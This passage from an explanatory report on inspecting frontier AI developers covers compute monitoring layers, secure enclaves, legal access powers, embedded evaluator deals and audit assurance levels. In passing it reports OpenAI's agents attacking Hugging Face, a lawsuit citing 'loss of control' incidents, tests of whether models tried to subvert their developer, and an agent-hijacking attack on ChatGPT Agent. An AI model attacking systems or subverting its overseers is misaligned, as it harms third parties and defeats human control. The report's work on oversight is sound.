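| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Could fit existing sites, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start with little preparation |
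| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three layers until there is much more research, construction and adversarial testing. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

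The plan from Baker and colleagues looks weaker against small projects than its number of layers suggests. They think chip features and network taps might be able to monitor even small-scale use of an advanced model, because these could give a full view of the code and data on each chip. They doubt that analogue sensors could, since a small job would fall within the margin of error. They also doubt the human layers, because so few people would need to know about a small project. That leaves chip features and network taps to detect a secretly fine-tuned model. Neither is ready, and both would have to cover every machine that could run the model.

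The layers may not fail independently either. Network taps and analogue sensors, for example, need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both at once.

Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors first ask for clarification. They could then move on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. If Larkfield couldn't explain its missing 5%, for example, the institute could ask for the records of the 18 busiest days and interview the engineers on duty. If the records or interviews revealed a second model, the institute could test it in the enclave.

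### Could closer monitoring expose too much?

A ledger accurate enough to reveal a hidden model would also contain a lot of information about legitimate work. Daley argues that this can make better monitoring self-defeating. While checking how a cluster is used, inspectors may learn how quickly a state can bring more chips into service, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national security work. A state that fears spying will restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side then demands closer inspection, and the fear of spying grows.

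Daley compares this to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. It asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections offered reassurance but also an opportunity for espionage. The two countries never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

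Baker and colleagues reply that enclaves, which are small computer clusters that both sides have secured, can process the monitoring data as well as the model. The enclave would take in Larkfield's power readings, network records and training logs, along with the samples of work to be repeated, and release only a result, such as "more than 98% explained". The institute would not learn which experiments Larkfield had run or what its engineers had discovered.

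This answers much of the objection, but an enclave can analyse only the data it receives. If Larkfield tampered with a power meter, the enclave would produce a validly signed result from false readings, so inspectors would still need to secure the meters and check for unmetered cables. Daley notes that even short summary reports could, over time, reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Reporting on a fixed schedule would reveal less than reporting after each training run, but it might delay a warning.

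Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks it is unproven that this could be achieved against a hostile state, and rival states would also have to agree on hardware they both trusted. Some leakage may still be tolerable. According to Baker's nuclear study, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

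## Who can demand this kind of access today?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand access to an advanced model. In the United States, most inspections are voluntary, and the developer often helps set the terms. None of these arrangements appears to require an enclave, and none gives inspectors a reliable way to reach a model that its developer has not declared.

The main arrangements stood as follows in late November 2026.

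| Arrangement | Who may inspect | What they may see | Can the developer refuse? | Does it cover undeclared models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other technical means, and source code | Only by risking a fine | If the Commission learns that they exist, and mostly if they are on the EU market |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A government group led by the National Security Agency | Models, for up to 30 days before release | Yes, at least formally | No |
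| California's SB 53 | State officials, through documents | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | It must supply the documents, but not the model | Only through the developer's own summaries |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR staff | Most of what the company's own risk teams see | Yes | Possibly, if the staff come across one |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Staff of the four organisations | Models, data and employees that OpenAI has approved | Yes | Some unreleased models, chosen by OpenAI |

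### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which include all frontier models, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or when it wants to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

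An enclave seems to count as one of those further means. But the article does not mention weights or activations, so a developer could argue that an API is enough, and the Commission would have to justify asking for more. The article also does not mention keeping the test questions from the developer.

The EU AI Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market. It excludes research and testing before that point, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Developers must notify the Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission finds a dangerous unreported model, it can apply the stricter rules on its own initiative, but the Act doesn't provide a way to find one.

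### American orders and state laws

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. Participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot impose new duties on companies without a law behind it. Still, developers may not feel free to refuse. That summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and De Mooy thinks companies probably comply because they expect refusing to be worse for them.

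The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell how deeply the government tests a model or what would count as failing. De Mooy accepts that some test methods should stay classified, but wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal.

She also warns against relying on training compute to decide which models to review. Several American proposals have used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a short fine-tuning run like Larkfield's would barely change the total. A model that Larkfield never planned to release would also not enter a pre-release review.

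California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

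It is valuable that California's SB 53 addresses internal use, because most of the other routes start with a model being prepared for public release. However, the law gives officials no general right to run tests. An official who doubted Larkfield's summary could ask about it but could not order the company to put the model in an enclave.

Voluntary testing can produce useful findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The centre found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to want those flaws found and fixed, but a developer has much less reason to invite a search for an ability that might delay a release.

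### Pledges to let evaluators in

Developers offered more access after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reports that the signatories agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

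Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

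Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. An enclave could partly address that last restriction by letting METR analyse activations without learning the architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, including unreleased ones. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

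Embedded evaluators could still find things that a test of a submitted model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded team can examine earlier versions, but it is less likely to hear about other models if it is assigned to a single training run.

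### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer should give. Its cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column below applies the levels to enclaves.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditors could still miss | What an enclave would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | An API to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | Secret questions and a signed record of which model took the test |
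| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, training and computing records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | A place to fine-tune the model, and a commitment to compare with the deployed one |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Private analysis of weights, logs and computing records |
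| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Surprise inspections, several independent teams, destructive tests of sample chips | Entirely new methods of cheating | The same analysis, if the enclave can withstand a very capable attacker |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 is possible today. In January 2026, the proposal suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

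At level 1, auditors can reach the model through an API, so an enclave mostly benefits the auditors by hiding their questions. The enclave becomes more useful to the developer at levels 2 and 3, where auditors want access to the model's internals. At level 4, auditors must assume that the developer may attack the enclave itself, so a commercial enclave in the developer's own data centre would provide only weak evidence, for the same reasons that rival states are a hard case.

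An enclave contributes much less to finding undeclared models. Level 2 explicitly does not let auditors rule out hidden training runs. At level 3, they could detect major ones, but through compute accounting rather than the enclave. At level 4, they are supposed to detect even relatively small ones, which seems very optimistic for late 2027, given how little computing a dangerous fine-tuning run may need.

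The levels also help in judging the embedded evaluators. At level 3, auditors could interview all relevant staff and continuously read internal communications about safety. OpenAI's assessors cannot do either. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to level 3, but METR may not see the architecture, which rules out full white-box access. The proposal has several authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it.

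### Why a developer might choose an enclave, or refuse everything

A developer that hands over its weights has to trust the inspector's security as well as its honesty. Evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including one in which attackers stole a key for running publicly available models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. To limit leaks, it also has internal rules, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how they sort information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Such rules reduce the number of people who can leak a secret, but an enclave can withhold the weights from all of the evaluator's staff.

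A developer might still refuse an enclave because, although it protects the weights, a bad finding could delay a product or end up in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Reuters reports that information relevant to a model's risks can also be valuable intellectual property, which has led to disputes over what evaluators may publish.

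Some invented figures show how these incentives might work. Suppose a leak of Larkfield's weights would cost the company $1 billion. It puts the chance of a leak at 1% if it gives the inspector a copy and 0.1% if it uses an enclave. It also sees a 5% chance that either inspection will find something that delays a product, at a cost of $200 million. The expected costs are

copy: 0.01 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $200 million = $20 million

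enclave: 0.001 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $200 million = $11 million

So Larkfield prefers the enclave to handing over a copy. But if refusing would cost only $5 million in lost goodwill, it prefers to refuse both. Now suppose Larkfield has a turnover of $10 billion and falls under the EU's rules. The maximum fine is $300 million, and even a 10% chance of paying it makes refusal cost $30 million on average, so Larkfield would choose the enclave.

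If the company knew that its model had a serious undeclared capability, the chance of a damaging finding would be much higher than 5%. A voluntary scheme is therefore most likely to lose the developers that inspectors most need to examine. Fines help, and pressure from customers and insurers could help too. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests making audits a requirement in government purchasing and clarifying which AI risks insurance covers, so that a developer that refused an inspection would also lose business.

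### When the developer chooses where inspectors look

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up an objection to many of these arrangements. Inspectors can see a great deal and still learn little about hidden capabilities if the developer chooses what they see.

OpenAI's agreements drew this criticism at once. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics raise similar concerns. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers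 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because outsiders learn from them what they are missing.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt, and it is reasonable to limit who can see a company's secrets. But an inspector looking for something the company has not declared needs to be free to follow leads the company did not choose.

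Suppose Larkfield has 50 versions of a model, one of which has a dangerous ability, and inspectors have time to test five. If Larkfield knows which version is dangerous and chooses the five, it can leave that version out. If the inspectors choose at random, they have a 10% chance of picking it, and they would need to test 25 versions to have an even chance. These odds assume that the list of 50 is complete.

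#### Proposed remedies

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public assessments that each try to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern and will test several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. A precise public claim is harder to evade than a general promise to be safe. However, whoever writes the claims can leave out an awkward subject. The subversion claim, for example, does not cover whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Outsiders should therefore have a say in which claims are tested.

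Evaluators can also publish the limits of their access. METR has said its report on Anthropic will do this. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, but it can publish information it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the institute asked for Larkfield's April model and Larkfield refused without explanation, the institute would count the refusal against the company. This rule seems well worth adopting, but it works only for models that inspectors know to ask for.

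### Who would do the inspecting?

Governments would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University), put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives away expertise. A similar limit would do more harm in AI, where they expect capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months and inspection methods to need constant revision. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying 100 AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which a group of governments could afford if they took the problem seriously.

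Skilled people also need enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators wrote in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, and one of them complained that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

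#### Independence

Evaluators who depend on developers for access or income may hesitate to criticise them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that staff at evaluation organisations fear losing access to models if they speak out. A commenter agrees that this is a serious problem but is less concerned about people moving between evaluators and developers, because few people have the necessary expertise and the same movement happens in finance.

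*Trust but Verify* illustrates how small that pool of experts is. After working on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI. Another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. Such moves make it sensible to require a waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it, though they are not evidence of bias.

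Employees may also be afraid to help inspectors. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

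For high-assurance audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. It also calls for an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign the auditors. A developer could then no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one, although it could still argue about what the auditor was allowed to see.
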